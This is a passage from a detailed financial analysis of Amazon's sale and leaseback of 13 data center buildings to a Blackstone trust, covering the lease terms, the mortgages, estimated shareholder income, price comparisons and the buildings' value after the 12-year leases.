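NIPSCO says its agreement with Amazon avoids that problem. Vince Parisi, the utility's president and chief operating officer, said existing customers would save about $1 billion over 15 years because Amazon would pay the full cost of the new energy infrastructure (Construction Review Online, 2025). That averages about $67 million a year, or about $135 a year for each of NIPSCO's nearly half a million electricity customers, although a factory would presumably save more than a household.

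The estimate comes from the utility that gains from the agreement. It covers only NIPSCO's customers and only 15 years, while a gas plant can run for 30 or more. Customers of Indiana Michigan Power, which supplies New Carlisle, rely instead on the 12-year commitment and the 80% minimum.

Entergy Mississippi has made a similar argument to NIPSCO's, that revenue from Amazon and other large customers helps pay for grid improvements that households would otherwise have to fund. As with NIPSCO, the benefit lasts only as long as those customers stay and pay enough.

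Residents at New Carlisle also complained about water. Amazon had to pump groundwater out of the soil to lay foundations, and it applied for permission to pump up to 2.2 million gallons an hour for two years. In 2025, state officials investigated whether the pumping had dried up neighbors' wells. The pumping was only needed for construction, so it would not continue at finished buildings, but it could resume as Amazon builds the remaining 14 at the site.

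金融界 describes Indiana and Mississippi as newer markets that attract data centers with land, power and favorable policies. At New Carlisle, county tax breaks could save Amazon more than $4 billion over 35 years. Amazon will keep most of the benefit of a tax break after selling its majority stake, because it will still pay the property tax. If a break ended early because of the sale, Amazon would normally pay the higher bill. The trust would be affected later, because higher taxes would make the buildings more expensive to occupy and could reduce the rent a future tenant would pay.

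The sale itself should change little for people who live nearby. Amazon will still run the computers, buy electricity from the same utility and pay the tax on the buildings. In the announcement, Prasad Kalyanaraman, the vice president in charge of AWS infrastructure, said that the partnership with Blackstone would let Amazon keep expanding responsibly with communities at the center of its plans. If Amazon uses the money from the sale to build more data centers in the area, residents will notice the construction far more than the change of owner.

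## How the sale and the lease back work

The deal leaves everything inside the buildings in place. It consists of several contracts that should take effect together. A sale-leaseback usually needs only a sale and a lease, according to Sean's *Sale-Leaseback, Explained* (2026). The Amazon deal also needs a joint venture agreement for each campus, because the seller remains a part owner.

### The steps of the sale

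In logical order, these are the steps at the closing:

1. Amazon transfers the 13 buildings to two joint ventures, one for each campus.
2. The trust puts in about $1.9 billion for 75.1% of the ventures, and Amazon affiliates keep 24.9%.
3. Subsidiaries of the ventures borrow about $2.5 billion against the buildings.
4. Amazon receives the trust's cash and the loan money, about $4.4 billion before transaction costs.
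5. Amazon Data Services, the tenant, leases every building, and its parent company guarantees the rent.
6. The rent starts.

The exact order of steps on closing day is not public. Lenders want signed leases before they lend, and a seller wants the money before it gives up the deeds, so the parties to such a deal usually sign all the documents in advance and release them at the same time.

Many AI financings are weakest at the last step, according to Sean. Investors in two Meta campuses in Louisiana and Texas spend their money at the start but receive rent only after Meta takes over the finished campuses in 2028 and 2029. The trust avoids that wait because its buildings are complete.

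The ventures' companies will own the 13 shells, and the trust will own most of the ventures. The trust therefore cannot sell or mortgage a building in its own name; the ventures must do so, under whatever rules their two owners have agreed. The Irish Times wrote, less precisely, that the trust will own the shells, and ServerNews' *AWS продаст Blackstone два кампуса ЦОД и тут же арендует их* (2026) describes Blackstone as the future owner of two AWS campuses. The sale may leave out much of each campus. If the Indiana buildings are at New Carlisle, for example, it leaves out at least nine others that Amazon has there.

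### How the rent reaches the two owners

Amazon Data Services will pay rent to the companies that own the buildings. Those companies will pay the mortgage lenders first and pass the rest to the ventures, which will divide it between the trust and Amazon's affiliates, presumably in proportion to their stakes. The trust will receive its share through its operating partnership, cover its manager's fees and other costs, and pay shareholders dividends from what remains.

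Suppose the rent is $100 and the mortgage interest is $40. Of the remaining $60, the trust gets about $45 and Amazon gets about $15. Amazon pays $100 in rent and gets about $15 back, so its net cost is about $85.

The lenders are paid before the owners, so the owners' income is less steady than the rent. If the rent in this example fell 30%, to $70, the lenders would still receive $40 and the trust's share would fall by half, from $45 to $22.50.

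Amazon covers property taxes, insurance and upkeep on top of the rent. It may pay the bills directly or reimburse the landlord. The trust's prospectus allowed for reimbursement, according to Quartr.

### The terms of the lease

The trust has published the main financial terms of the leases but not the detailed clauses. The table separates the two.

| Subject | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| First term | 12 years on average | The end date for each building |
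| Renewals | Two, of 10 years each | Who may choose them, and how much notice is due |
| Rent | Rises 2.75% a year | How the parties set the rent on renewal |
| Costs | Tenant pays taxes, insurance and upkeep | Who replaces a roof or other structural parts |
| Guarantee | Amazon.com guarantees the rent | Whether the guarantee covers renewals |
| Early exit | Nothing | Any right to end a lease early or buy a building |

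Almost certainly, only Amazon can choose to renew. Renewal options normally belong to the tenant, and Rojas mentions this one among Amazon's lease terms. If the landlord could also insist on renewal, Amazon would owe rent for 32 years, and the trust would have good reason to advertise a 32-year lease rather than a 12-year one.

金融界 concludes that Amazon has locked in the use of the buildings for about 30 years. That is right if Amazon holds the renewal option and finds the renewal rent acceptable. The landlord can count on Amazon as a tenant for only the first 12 years.

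It is also unclear whether Amazon must renew all the buildings together. If each building has its own lease, Amazon could keep the best ones and leave the rest, but if one lease covers a whole campus, the landlord can insist that Amazon renew all of it or none. The trust's use of an average suggests that there is more than one lease, though there could be just one for each campus.

If Amazon renews, the rent could follow one of two common formulas. Under the first, the old rent keeps rising at the same rate. At 2.75% a year, Amazon would pay about $485 million in year 13 and $812 million in year 32, for a total of $17.6 billion over all 32 years. Under the second, the parties reset the rent to the market level, often using appraisers.

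A fixed formula for the renewal rent favors Amazon because Amazon holds the option to renew. If similar buildings rented for $600 million in year 13, Amazon would renew at $485 million and save $115 million that year. If they rented for $400 million, Amazon could decline to renew at the formula rent and bargain for less by threatening to leave. If the rent instead reset to the market rate, Amazon would lose the saving in the first case, though moving costs would still give it a reason to stay.

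The notice period determines how long the ventures have to look for another tenant. If Amazon must announce its choice two years before a lease ends, the search can begin at the end of year 10. With six months' notice, a large building could easily stand empty for a while, and the ventures would still owe interest on any remaining debt.

### The rent over 12 years

The trust has not published a rent schedule, so the table is an estimate based on the trust's figures. It starts from the first-year income of about $350 million (7.0% of $5.0 billion), which is close to the rent. The estimate assumes that every lease runs for exactly 12 years and that the rent rises on each anniversary of the closing.

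| Year | Rent ($ million) | Total so far ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 350 |
| 2 | 360 | 710 |
| 3 | 370 | 1,079 |
| 4 | 380 | 1,459 |
| 5 | 390 | 1,849 |
| 6 | 401 | 2,250 |
| 7 | 412 | 2,662 |
| 8 | 423 | 3,085 |
| 9 | 435 | 3,520 |
| 10 | 447 | 3,966 |
| 11 | 459 | 4,426 |
| 12 | 472 | 4,897 |

Each year's rent is the previous year's multiplied by 1.0275, and the total for the first term is about $4.9 billion.

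The trust rounded the value and the cap rate used in the estimate. A value between $4.95 billion and $5.05 billion and a cap rate between 6.95% and 7.05% would give first-year income of $344 million to $356 million and total income of $4.8 billion to $5.0 billion. The different end dates of the leases matter more in the last years. Nine leases of 13 years and four of 10 years would also average about 12 years, but the rent would fall sharply after year 10 unless Amazon renewed the four short leases.

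The total nearly equals the value of the buildings by coincidence. The owners will not have earned back the price by year 12, because much of the rent goes to the lenders as interest.

The yearly rent increase is fixed, so it doesn't follow inflation. If prices rise 2% a year, the rent in year 12 will be worth $379 million in year-one dollars. If they rise 4% a year, it will be worth only $306 million, so the landlord's real income will have fallen despite the increases.

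金融界 warns that the rent increases might not keep up with interest rates or with the cost of energy and operations. Interest rates are a real risk, because the ventures may have to refinance their mortgages at a higher rate. But energy and operating costs are a much smaller risk to the landlord, since Amazon pays nearly all of them.

### Who guarantees the rent

The trust's 8-K names Amazon.com as the guarantor. The credit rating supports this, since secwatch.observer attributes the AA rating from S&P to the tenant's parent. Reports that name AWS instead may be using "AWS" loosely for any Amazon company involved in data centers. Dina, for instance, writes that AWS will lease the buildings, although the formal tenant is Amazon Data Services.

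A parent company normally does not owe its subsidiaries' debts, so without a guarantee the landlord could claim unpaid rent only from Amazon Data Services, which Amazon could in principle leave with too little money to pay. The guarantee lets the landlord demand the missing rent from Amazon.com.

Global Data Center Hub describes the rent as guaranteed for 12 years, which is the first term. It is not public whether the guarantee would continue if the tenant renews, though landlords usually ask for this and the ventures would have good reason to. It is also not public whether the guarantee covers taxes, insurance and repairs. If it does not, the ventures would have less protection than it seems, because an unpaid property tax bill can lead to a claim on the building.

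Amazon has agreed to pay rent but not to make up a fall in the value of the buildings. Some tenants also give a *residual value guarantee*, which obliges them to compensate the owner if a property is worth less than an agreed sum at the end of the lease. Sean puts Meta's guarantees of this kind for its two campuses at up to $41.5 billion. Sean explains that investors usually ask for one when the tenant wants a short lease, because they have fewer years of rent to rely on. The trust has announced no such guarantee from Amazon, but it has 12 years of rent. The two owners and possibly the lenders bear the risk that the buildings will be worth less after that.

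### If Amazon leaves a building, defaults or wants it back

Amazon would normally still owe rent if it moved out of a building before the lease ended. Rent on an average building is about $27 million in the first year. If Amazon left one at the end of year eight, it would still owe about $139 million in rent for the last four years, plus taxes, insurance and upkeep. The published terms include no right to end a lease early. If the full leases contain one, the 12 years of rent are less certain.

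Amazon would more likely look for another company to take over the space. Commercial leases often allow this, sometimes only with the landlord's consent. The original tenant and its guarantor usually remain responsible if the new tenant fails to pay. This can benefit the landlord, which then has two companies to claim from.

If a fire or tornado damages a building, the strictest triple-net leases require the tenant to rebuild it and keep paying rent in the meantime. Under milder ones, the rent stops, or the tenant may leave if the repairs would take too long. The insurance Amazon pays for would probably cover much of the damage to the building in either case, but under a milder lease the landlord would need extra cover for lost rent to protect its income.

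If Amazon Data Services missed a payment, the landlord would usually give it a short period to pay and then demand the money from Amazon.com. If neither paid, the landlord could sue, end the lease and look for a new tenant, though it might have to wait for Amazon to remove its equipment. The leases probably allow more time for minor breaches, such as a late repair, than for unpaid rent.

A tenant's bankruptcy could reduce what the landlord recovers. American law lets a bankrupt tenant keep the leases it needs, if it pays what it owes on them, and give up the rest. For a lease the tenant gives up, the law limits the landlord's claim for future rent to one year's rent or 15% of the remaining term, whichever is greater, with a maximum of three years. If all the Amazon leases were given up at the start, the claim would be between about $640 million and $735 million, depending on how the court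 calculated it, compared with $4.9 billion of rent.

That limit would not normally protect a solvent guarantor. If only Amazon Data Services went bankrupt, the landlord could pursue Amazon.com for the rest of its loss. If Amazon.com went bankrupt too, the landlord would probably face the same limit on the guarantee and would have to share what was left with Amazon's other creditors. 金融界 compares the trust's purchase to a bond backed by a technology giant. The comparison works while Amazon pays, but in a bankruptcy a bondholder can usually claim the full amount of the loan, while a landlord gets the building back but cannot claim the full rent.

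Amazon also needs protection if its landlord defaults. If a venture fails to repay its mortgage, the lender could take the buildings and, in some circumstances, remove Amazon even if it has paid all its rent. Large tenants therefore ask lenders to sign a *non-disturbance agreement*, a promise to leave the tenant in place as long as it pays. Amazon probably asked for one, because its equipment in these buildings will be worth several times the mortgages.

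The trust has not announced any right for Amazon to buy the buildings back. An option to repurchase could prevent Amazon from treating the deal as a sale in its accounts. Joint venture agreements often include a weaker right, called a *right of first offer*, which requires an owner that wants to sell to give the other side a chance to bid first.

Without such a right, Amazon would have to negotiate. If the portfolio were still worth $5.0 billion and the ventures still owed $2.5 billion, the trust's stake would be worth about $1.9 billion. Amazon would have to pay that much and either repay the mortgages or leave them in place. The trust could ask for more, since no other buyer would need these buildings as much.

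### What Amazon's 24.9% does for each side

Because Amazon kept a stake, the trust had to raise less money. With the same mortgages, buying 100% would have taken about $2.5 billion in cash, roughly $500 million more than the trust collected in its IPO. The stake also gives the trust some assurance about the property, since a seller that knows of a serious defect would rather not keep a quarter of the building.

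Amazon's stake lets it keep a share of any rise in value. The next table shows what each side's holding would be worth if the ventures still owed $2.5 billion and split everything between the two sides in proportion to their stakes. The values are examples, not forecasts.

| Value of the buildings | Left after the mortgages | Trust's 75.1% | Amazon's 24.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.0 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.13 billion | $0.37 billion |
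| $5.0 billion | $2.5 billion | $1.88 billion | $0.62 billion |
| $6.0 billion | $3.5 billion | $2.63 billion | $0.87 billion |

Amazon's 24.9% stake probably has a tax explanation, although the trust has not given one. Rent does not count toward a REIT's income tests if the REIT owns 10% or more of its tenant. For this rule, the tax code treats a partnership as owning any shares that belong to a partner with 25% or more of the partnership. The ventures are probably partnerships for tax purposes. If an Amazon affiliate held 25% of one, the law could treat the venture as an owner of its own tenant, and the rent might no longer qualify.

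The trust's 75.1% stake is a controlling interest, according to secwatch.observer. Amazon runs and maintains the buildings, so the landlord mainly collects rent, pays the lenders and keeps accounts. Control matters more for rare decisions, such as when to sell a building or replace a mortgage.

A minority owner can usually veto some decisions, typically a sale of the whole property, a large new loan, a change to the venture agreement or a bankruptcy filing. The trust has not published the list of veto rights for the Amazon ventures. Amazon would have reason to want a say over who can buy the trust's stake, since it would not want Microsoft or Google as its landlord.

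Amazon and the trust both want the buildings to stay valuable, but their interests conflict over the rent. If Amazon negotiated a renewal that cut the rent by $10 million a year, it would save $10 million as the tenant and lose about $2.5 million as a part owner. Its net gain of about $7.5 million a year would be the trust's loss. Joint venture agreements therefore often exclude an owner that is also the tenant from decisions about enforcing or changing the lease. The trust would need such a clause to exercise its control when its interests conflict with Amazon's.

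Amazon's stake in the two ventures is also small relative to its spending. Rojas reports that the company expects capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026, or about $0.6 billion a day, which is roughly what the stake is worth. The stake alone is therefore unlikely to keep Amazon in a building that no longer suits it.

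## The price, the mortgages and the trust's return

The $5.0 billion value consists of the trust's cash, the mortgages and Amazon's stake, which is the smallest part at about $0.6 billion. The cash and the mortgages determine how much Amazon receives at the closing. The mortgages also determine how much of the rent is left for BXDC's shareholders.

### Where the money comes from and where it goes

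The mortgages finance half of the data centers' value. The other half is *equity*, the owners' share after debt. The trust holds 75.1% of the equity and Amazon holds 24.9%.

| Sources | $ billion | Uses | $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 2.5 | Cash for Amazon, and transaction costs | 4.4 |
| Trust's cash | 1.9 | Amazon's stake | 0.6 |
| Amazon's stake | 0.6 | | |
| Total | 5.0 | Total | 5.0 |

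Amazon's stake appears on both sides because Amazon transfers whole buildings and takes part of the price as a share in the ventures instead of cash.

The $4.4 billion is a calculated figure. Amazon will get somewhat less because the $5.0 billion includes transaction costs, according to secwatch.observer. If those costs were 1% of the value, or $50 million, Amazon would receive about $4.3 billion.

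The contract also sets a minimum amount of cash that Amazon's affiliates must receive at closing, according to Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust's 8-K. This protects Amazon if the lenders advance less than promised. The trust, which has little cash to spare, would then presumably have to put in more itself.

The trust has to pay $1.9 billion, which the money from the IPO covers with about $100 million left over. 金融界 put the trust's contribution at nearly $3.75 billion and concluded that the IPO money fell almost $2 billion short, because it took 75.1% of the full value without first subtracting the mortgages.

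### How debt changes the return

At the deal's cap rate of 7%, $100 of property brings in $7 a year. An owner who pays the whole $100 in cash earns 7%. An owner who puts in $50 and borrows $50 at 5.5% pays $2.75 in interest and keeps $4.25, which is 8.5% of the $50 invested.

The general formula is:

equity yield = cap rate + (cap rate − interest rate) × debt ÷ equity

The ventures' debt-to-equity ratio is about 1, so borrowing raises or lowers the owners' return by about the difference between the cap rate and the interest rate. At 6.5% interest they earn 7.5%. At 7% the debt makes no difference, and at 8% they earn 6%, less than the 7% they would earn without borrowing.

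The loan rate therefore matters a great deal to shareholders, but the trust omitted both the rate and the due date from its description of the loans in the 8-K. The estimates below assume a rate of 6%, or $150 million of interest a year.

At that rate, the first year's rent would cover the interest 2.3 times, and the buildings would have to lose half their value before a lender that seized them lost any principal. This protection helps explain why lenders would accept non-recourse loans.

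Debt also makes the owners' income grow faster than the rent. In the second year the rent rises 2.75%, or about $10 million. If the interest stays at $150 million, the owners keep the whole increase, and their income rises nearly 5%, from $200 million to about $210 million.

The ventures risk having to replace their loans at a higher interest rate before the leases end, because commercial mortgages often run for five to ten years and these leases run for 12. If the loans fall due after five years and new ones cost 8%, annual interest would rise from $150 million to $200 million. The rent in year six should be about $401 million, which would leave the owners $201 million. That is almost exactly what they kept in year one, because the extra interest would absorb five years of rent increases.

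金融界 makes the same point about the gap between the 7% yield and the cost of borrowing, and warns that if the gap turns negative, borrowing magnifies losses just as it magnifies gains. With a fixed-rate loan, the owners would face that risk when they refinance, because a rise in market rates would not change their borrowing cost before then.

### What a BXDC share might earn

The next table estimates the trust's cash income in the first full year after the closing.

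| | $ million | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Net operating income of both ventures | 350 | 7.0% of $5.0 billion |
| Mortgage interest | −150 | 6% on $2.5 billion, with no repayment of principal |
| Amazon's share of the rest | −50 | 24.9% of $200 million |
| Trust's share | 150 | 75.1% of $200 million |
| Base management fee | −17 | 1% of market value at $17.22 a share, no incentive fee |
| Administration and credit line | −13 | Costs from mid-May to June at a yearly rate, without one-time items |
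| Interest on remaining cash | 4 | About 3.5% on $100 million |
| Income for shareholders | 124 | |

The trust sold 100.6 million shares, and the 1% bonus that Renaissance Capital described brings the total to about 101.6 million. Dividing $124 million by that number gives $1.22 a share, which is 6.1% of the $20 IPO price and 7.1% of a share price of $17.22.

The trust's share of the ventures' income is about 8% of the $1.9 billion it invests. The buildings earn 7%, and the mortgages add about $19 million a year to what the trust would earn at that rate. The management fee and other costs are $30 million, a fifth of the trust's share of the income, so a shareholder who bought at $20 earns less than 7%.

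The interest rate is the weakest assumption in the estimate. Each half point moves the result by about nine cents a share.

| Mortgage rate | Yield on the ventures' equity | Income per BXDC share |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0% | 9.0% | $1.41 |
| 5.5% | 8.5% | $1.31 |
| 6.0% | 8.0% | $1.22 |
| 6.5% | 7.5% | $1.13 |
| 7.0% | 7.0% | $1.04 |
| 8.0% | 6.0% | $0.85 |

The loans may also require the ventures to repay principal. On a 30-year repayment schedule at 6%, the ventures would pay the lenders $180 million a year instead of $150 million. The trust would have about 22 cents less per share to distribute, although the extra payments would reduce its debt.

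Even the low estimates are well above what Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust has been earning. In the third quarter, the trust reported FFO of 15 cents a share and adjusted FFO of 17 cents, according to secwatch.observer. Those figures annualize to 60 and 68 cents, and a fee waiver was in effect at the time. Fourth-quarter results will be a poor guide to the new buildings' earnings, because a December closing leaves at most a few weeks of rent. On its August call, the trust warned that its early results did not indicate what it would earn once it had invested the money.

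Later FFO figures will also need care, because accounting rules generally require a landlord with fixed rent increases to report the average rent over the lease rather than the rent it collects. The average over 12 years is about $408 million a year, $58 million more than the first year's cash rent. The trust's portion of that difference is about 43 cents a share, so BXDC could report FFO of about $1.65 a share in a year when it took in $1.22. Adjusted FFO normally removes this difference and is the better guide to what the trust can pay out.

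Renaissance Capital noted at the time of the IPO that the trust planned quarterly distributions. If it paid out all of the estimated $1.22, shareholders would get about 30 cents a quarter.

The law would probably let the trust pay much less, because the 90% payout rule applies to taxable income, which is what remains after depreciation. Tax law generally spreads the cost of commercial buildings over 39 years. If buildings make up $4.5 billion of the value and the rest is land, the yearly deduction would be about $115 million, and the trust's share $87 million. That would leave about $37 million of taxable income and a minimum payout of roughly 33 cents a share for the year. Most REITs pay well above the minimum because their shareholders want the dividend, but the trust would have some room to keep cash for new purchases.

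### Testing the price

The portfolio's value works out to $7.7 million per megawatt of computing capacity, near the bottom of the $7 million to $12 million range that 金融界 gives for recent sales of large data centers in North America. 金融界 also gives $5.8 million per megawatt for the trust's stake, but that figure divides three quarters of the value by all of the megawatts. The trust is buying three quarters of both, so its price per megawatt is also $7.7 million.

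The Amazon buildings look far cheaper still when compared with three data centers in northern Virginia. In June, Digital Realty, one of the largest data center REITs, bought Blackstone's stake in those three at a value of $7.8 billion for 288 megawatts, or $27 million per megawatt.

| | Amazon buildings | Digital Realty purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Full value | $5.0 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Computing capacity | 647 megawatts | 288 megawatts |
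| Value per megawatt | $7.7 million | $27.1 million |
| Cap rate | 7.0% | Over 6.5% |
| First-year income per megawatt (derived) | $0.54 million | About $1.76 million |
| Lease length | 12 years on average | 15 years |
| Yearly rent increase | 2.75% | 3.6% |
| Tenants | Amazon, rated AA | Three hyperscalers, rated AA− on average |
| State of the buildings | Finished | Two due to stabilize in early 2027, one in early 2028 |

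As in the Amazon deal, the headline value differed from what the buyer paid. Digital Realty paid Blackstone $3.5 billion for an average stake of 64%, with $1.2 billion in cash and the rest in its own shares. The $7.8 billion also includes the debt Digital Realty took over and the money still needed to finish construction. It is therefore a price for completed buildings, which makes the comparison with Amazon's reasonably fair.

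The difference in value, about $19 million per megawatt, comes mostly from the rent. The Virginia buildings should earn more than three times as much per megawatt. At Amazon's cap rate of 7%, they would still be worth about $25 million per megawatt. So roughly $17 million of the gap comes from higher rent, and only about $2 million comes from a buyer's willingness to pay more for each dollar of rent.

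Equipment is one reason for the higher rent. The Virginia figure is about $147 per kilowatt a month, which appears to be rent for a data center with cooling, generators and electrical gear already installed. Amazon's tenant company will pay about $45 per kilowatt a month and supply most of that equipment itself.

Digital Realty did not publish a split between building and equipment, so any estimate of the equipment's share is rough. BXDC's August presentation assumed a cost of $15 million per megawatt for the data centers it might buy. If that is the cost of a fully equipped building, the equipment accounts for about $7 million per megawatt, or a little over a third of the gap. The rest would have to come from factors such as land prices and scarce power in the country's largest data center market, and the developers' profit.

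Price per megawatt is therefore a poor test of whether the trust overpaid. A similar problem affects another deal that 金融界 mentions, in which Singapore's state investor GIC and Saudi Telecom were bidding for a stake in the British developer PureDC at a valuation of about $8 billion. PureDC has more than 1,000 megawatts, which suggests a price of less than $8 million per megawatt, but some of that capacity is still under development.

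The cap rate is a better test because it compares the price with the income. The trust's cap rate is up to half a percentage point higher than Digital Realty's was. At a 6.5% cap rate, the same $350 million of income would have cost about $5.4 billion, so the discount is almost $400 million.

In return, the trust accepts one tenant instead of three, less established locations and slower rent growth. The slower growth alone eventually erases the Amazon buildings' income advantage. For every $100 of value, the Amazon buildings start at $7.00 of income and the Virginia buildings at $6.50 or a little more. With yearly increases of 2.75% and 3.6% respectively, both earn about $8.94 in year ten. After that, the Virginia buildings earn more. Their leases also last three years longer.

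On these terms the trust's price looks ordinary rather than cheap. The 7% yield is near the top of the trust's target range, and at the low end, 5.75%, the same income would have cost $6.1 billion. But the trust set that range mainly for established markets, and a buyer should want a higher yield than usual for buildings in Mississippi.

金融界 treats the 7% as a sign that big investors will pay for power connections but not for the belief that the AI boom will last forever. One deal is too little evidence for that conclusion, and the location and single tenant would justify a higher cap rate even if every investor expected the boom to continue.

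In a sale-leaseback, the buyer and seller negotiate the price and the rent together. If Amazon had offered to pay $420 million a year in rent, the trust could have paid $6.0 billion at the same 7% cap rate. Amazon would have received $1 billion more at the start and paid it back through the rent. BXDC's shareholders would see the same cap rate, but the rent on their buildings might fall sharply when the leases ended. The low rent per megawatt eases this concern somewhat, but it needs to be compared with rents for other empty shells in Indiana and Mississippi, not equipped buildings in Virginia.

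### How investors and analysts responded

BXDC's shares traded as high as $22.90 after the IPO, according to Google, and closed at $20.20 on 4 August, according to FinancialContent's *Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust Inc. Common Stock (NYSE:BXDC) Stock Quote* (2026). By early November they had fallen to $15.35, about 23% below the IPO price by 金融界's calculation. The trust still held almost nothing but cash, about $2 billion of it, but investors valued it at roughly $1.6 billion.

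On the day of the announcement, the trust's shares rose more than 9% at one point but stayed below $20. If they started the day near the November low, that rise added about $140 million to its market value. Investors had reason to be pleased because the trust was about to replace cash earning around 3.5% with buildings earning twice as much before debt. 金融界 called the reaction a cautious vote in favor.

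The share price also implies a cap rate. At $17.22, the shares were worth $1.73 billion. Adding the trust's $1.88 billion share of the mortgages and subtracting the $100 million of leftover cash gives $3.51 billion, which is what investors would effectively pay for the trust's part of the buildings. That part should earn $263 million a year, a cap rate of 7.5%. At a share price of $15.35, the cap rate is 7.9%.

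Part of the discount may be the cost of the manager, so a rate above 7.0% does not necessarily mean that investors think the trust overpaid. A fee of $17 million a year, valued at the same 7% as the rent, comes to about $240 million, or $2.40 a share, which is most of the difference between $17.22 and $20.

Analysts were more optimistic than the market before the deal. Google listed eight of them, of whom three recommended the shares and five advised investors to hold. Their price targets ranged from $21 to $26 and averaged $23.33. The latest rating shown there dates from 8 September, two months before the trust signed the contract, so none of these figures reflects the Amazon purchase.

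At the analysts' target of $23.33, the implied cap rate on the Amazon buildings would be about 6.3%, lower than in the Digital Realty deal. That target is hard to justify with these buildings alone. It makes more sense if the analysts expected the trust to keep making profitable purchases.

Some of the analysts work for banks that earn money from the trust. Dina names Morgan Stanley, Citi and JP Morgan among the six financial advisers on the Amazon deal, and all three have analysts who cover the shares. Banks must keep research separate from deal-making, and the Citi and JP Morgan analysts both had neutral ratings.

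### Paying for the next purchase

Pell wants to do more of these deals. In an interview that Rojas quoted, he called the purchase a "roadmap" for similar deals with hyperscalers or developers. The trust says that buying directly from hyperscalers doubles the market open to it. But it is constrained more by cash than by finding buildings. It has only about $100 million left, so it needs new money for almost anything in its target size range.

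REITs usually raise money by issuing new shares, but whether this helps existing shareholders depends on the share price. Suppose the trust buys a $1 billion building at a 7% cap rate and pays half with a 6% mortgage and half with new shares. Each year the building earns $70 million, the interest is $30 million, and the manager's fee on the new shares is about $5 million, so the purchase adds $35 million. The table shows the effect on the estimated $1.22 a share if nothing else changes.

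| Price of the new shares | Shares needed | Income per share afterward |
|---|---|---|
| $20.00 | 25.0 million | $1.26 |
| $17.22 | 29.0 million | $1.22 |
| $15.35 | 32.6 million | $1.19 |

The purchase leaves existing shareholders slightly better off at the IPO price, no better or worse off at $17.22, and worse off at the November low.

The trust could avoid selling cheap shares by drawing on its $1 billion line of credit for the part of a purchase that a mortgage doesn't cover. But buying a $1 billion building entirely with debt would raise its total debt from 50% of its property's value to about 60%, and its long-term target is 40%. To get from 50% to the target without paying down the Amazon mortgages, it would have to add about $940 million of debt-free property. At $17.22 a share, it would have to sell almost 55 million new shares to pay for that, more than half the number it has now.

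The trust could also ask the next seller to keep a larger stake, as Amazon did when it kept a quarter, or to take units in the operating partnership instead of cash. Either would reduce the money the trust has to raise. But a seller that accepts units would want them priced near the market value of the shares, so a low share price would make paying in units expensive too.

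## What the buildings may be worth after 12 years

The rent from the first leases should total about $4.9 billion over 12 years, almost exactly what the buildings are worth today. If Amazon then left and nobody else wanted the buildings, owners who had paid in cash would roughly break even. Their profit therefore depends on the *residual value*, which is what the buildings are worth when the first leases end.

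### Three outcomes before debt

The estimates below treat both owners as one buyer that pays $5.0 billion in cash, collects the rent at the end of each year and sells after year 12. They leave out selling costs and the trust's management fee. In millions of dollars:

rent in year t = 350 × 1.0275^(t − 1)

5,000 = sum of [rent in year t ÷ (1 + r)^t] for years 1 to 12 + sale price ÷ (1 + r)^12

The yearly return, r, is the interest rate at which a savings account opened with $5.0 billion could pay out the same rent each year and the sale price at the end, with nothing left over.

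| $ million | Worthless in year 12 | Sale that gives a 7% return | Sale at a 7% cap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid at the start | −5,000 | −5,000 | −5,000 |
| Rent in year 1 | 350 | 350 | 350 |
| Rent in years 2 to 11, rising from 360 to 459 a year | 4,076 | 4,076 | 4,076 |
| Rent in year 12 | 472 | 472 | 472 |
| Sale price in year 12 | 0 | 4,118 | 6,924 |
| Yearly return | −0.3% | 7.0% | 9.75% |

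If the properties were worth nothing after 12 years, the owners would lose only about $100 million, though they would also have earned nothing on their money in that time. This is the worst case, because at least the land would keep some value.

In the best of the three cases, the next buyer accepts the same 7% cap rate and Amazon's rent continues on its current schedule. The price is the rent for year 13 divided by the cap rate:

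350 × 1.0275^12 ÷ 0.07 = 6,924

Each year the owners collect income equal to 7% of the buildings' value (the cap rate), and that value rises 2.75% with the rent, for a total return of 9.75% a year.

To earn 7% a year, the owners need a sale price of about $4.1 billion, or 82% of today's value. The formula takes what $5.0 billion would grow to at 7% and subtracts what the rent would grow to if the owners reinvested it at the same rate:

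5,000 × 1.07^12 − sum of [rent in year t × 1.07^(12 − t)] = 11,261 − 7,143 = 4,118

The next table shows the same calculation for five of the 12 years, and how much of the price the owners still have to recover.

| Year | Still to recover at start ($ million) | 7% return on that | Rent | Still to recover at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 350 | 350 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 350 | 360 | 4,990 |
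| 6 | 4,894 | 343 | 401 | 4,836 |
| 9 | 4,673 | 327 | 435 | 4,565 |
| 12 | 4,289 | 300 | 472 | 4,118 |

The last row is off by $1 million because of rounding. The first year's rent is just enough to pay the 7% return, so only the later rent increases go toward recovering the price. By year 12, they have recovered less than a fifth of it.

At a 7% cap rate, buildings worth $4.1 billion need to earn $288 million a year. That is about 40% less than the rent due in year 13, so the owners could accept a rent cut of that size and still earn 7% on the $4.1 billion.

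A 7% cap rate may be optimistic for 2038. Baxtel's *Digital Realty Buys Blackstone Stake in Three Virginia Data Centers* reported that Digital Realty accepted a lower rate in northern Virginia, but for new buildings with 15-year leases. In 2038 a buyer of the Amazon buildings would get 12-year-old shells and, if Amazon had just renewed, a ten-year lease. At an 8% cap rate, the price would be $6.1 billion and the return 9.0%. At 10%, the price would be $4.8 billion and the return 7.8%. The cap rate matters much less than whether a tenant is paying close to the scheduled rent.

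### How the mortgages widen the range

Borrowing increases the owners' percentage gains and most of their percentage losses, because the debt stays the same when the value of the buildings changes. If the ventures still owe $2.5 billion in year 12 and the buildings sell for $6.9 billion, the buildings have gained 38%, but the owners' share after repaying the loan has gained 77%. If the buildings sell for $4.1 billion, they have lost 18% and the owners' share has lost 35%. If they sell for $2.5 billion, the owners have nothing left after repaying the loan.

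Below that point, the lender bears any further losses because the loan is non-recourse. At the 6% rate assumed earlier, 12 years of rent minus interest comes to about $3.1 billion. If the buildings were worthless, the owners could keep that money and hand the buildings to the lender, which would leave them better off than if they had paid cash.

Lenders know this, so they often set an earlier due date or keep the spare rent if a tenant has not renewed by an agreed time. If the loan fell due after ten years and the owners could not refinance it, they could lose the buildings and the last two years of rent. By then they would have collected just under $2.5 billion, about as much as they invested.

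### What past renewals show

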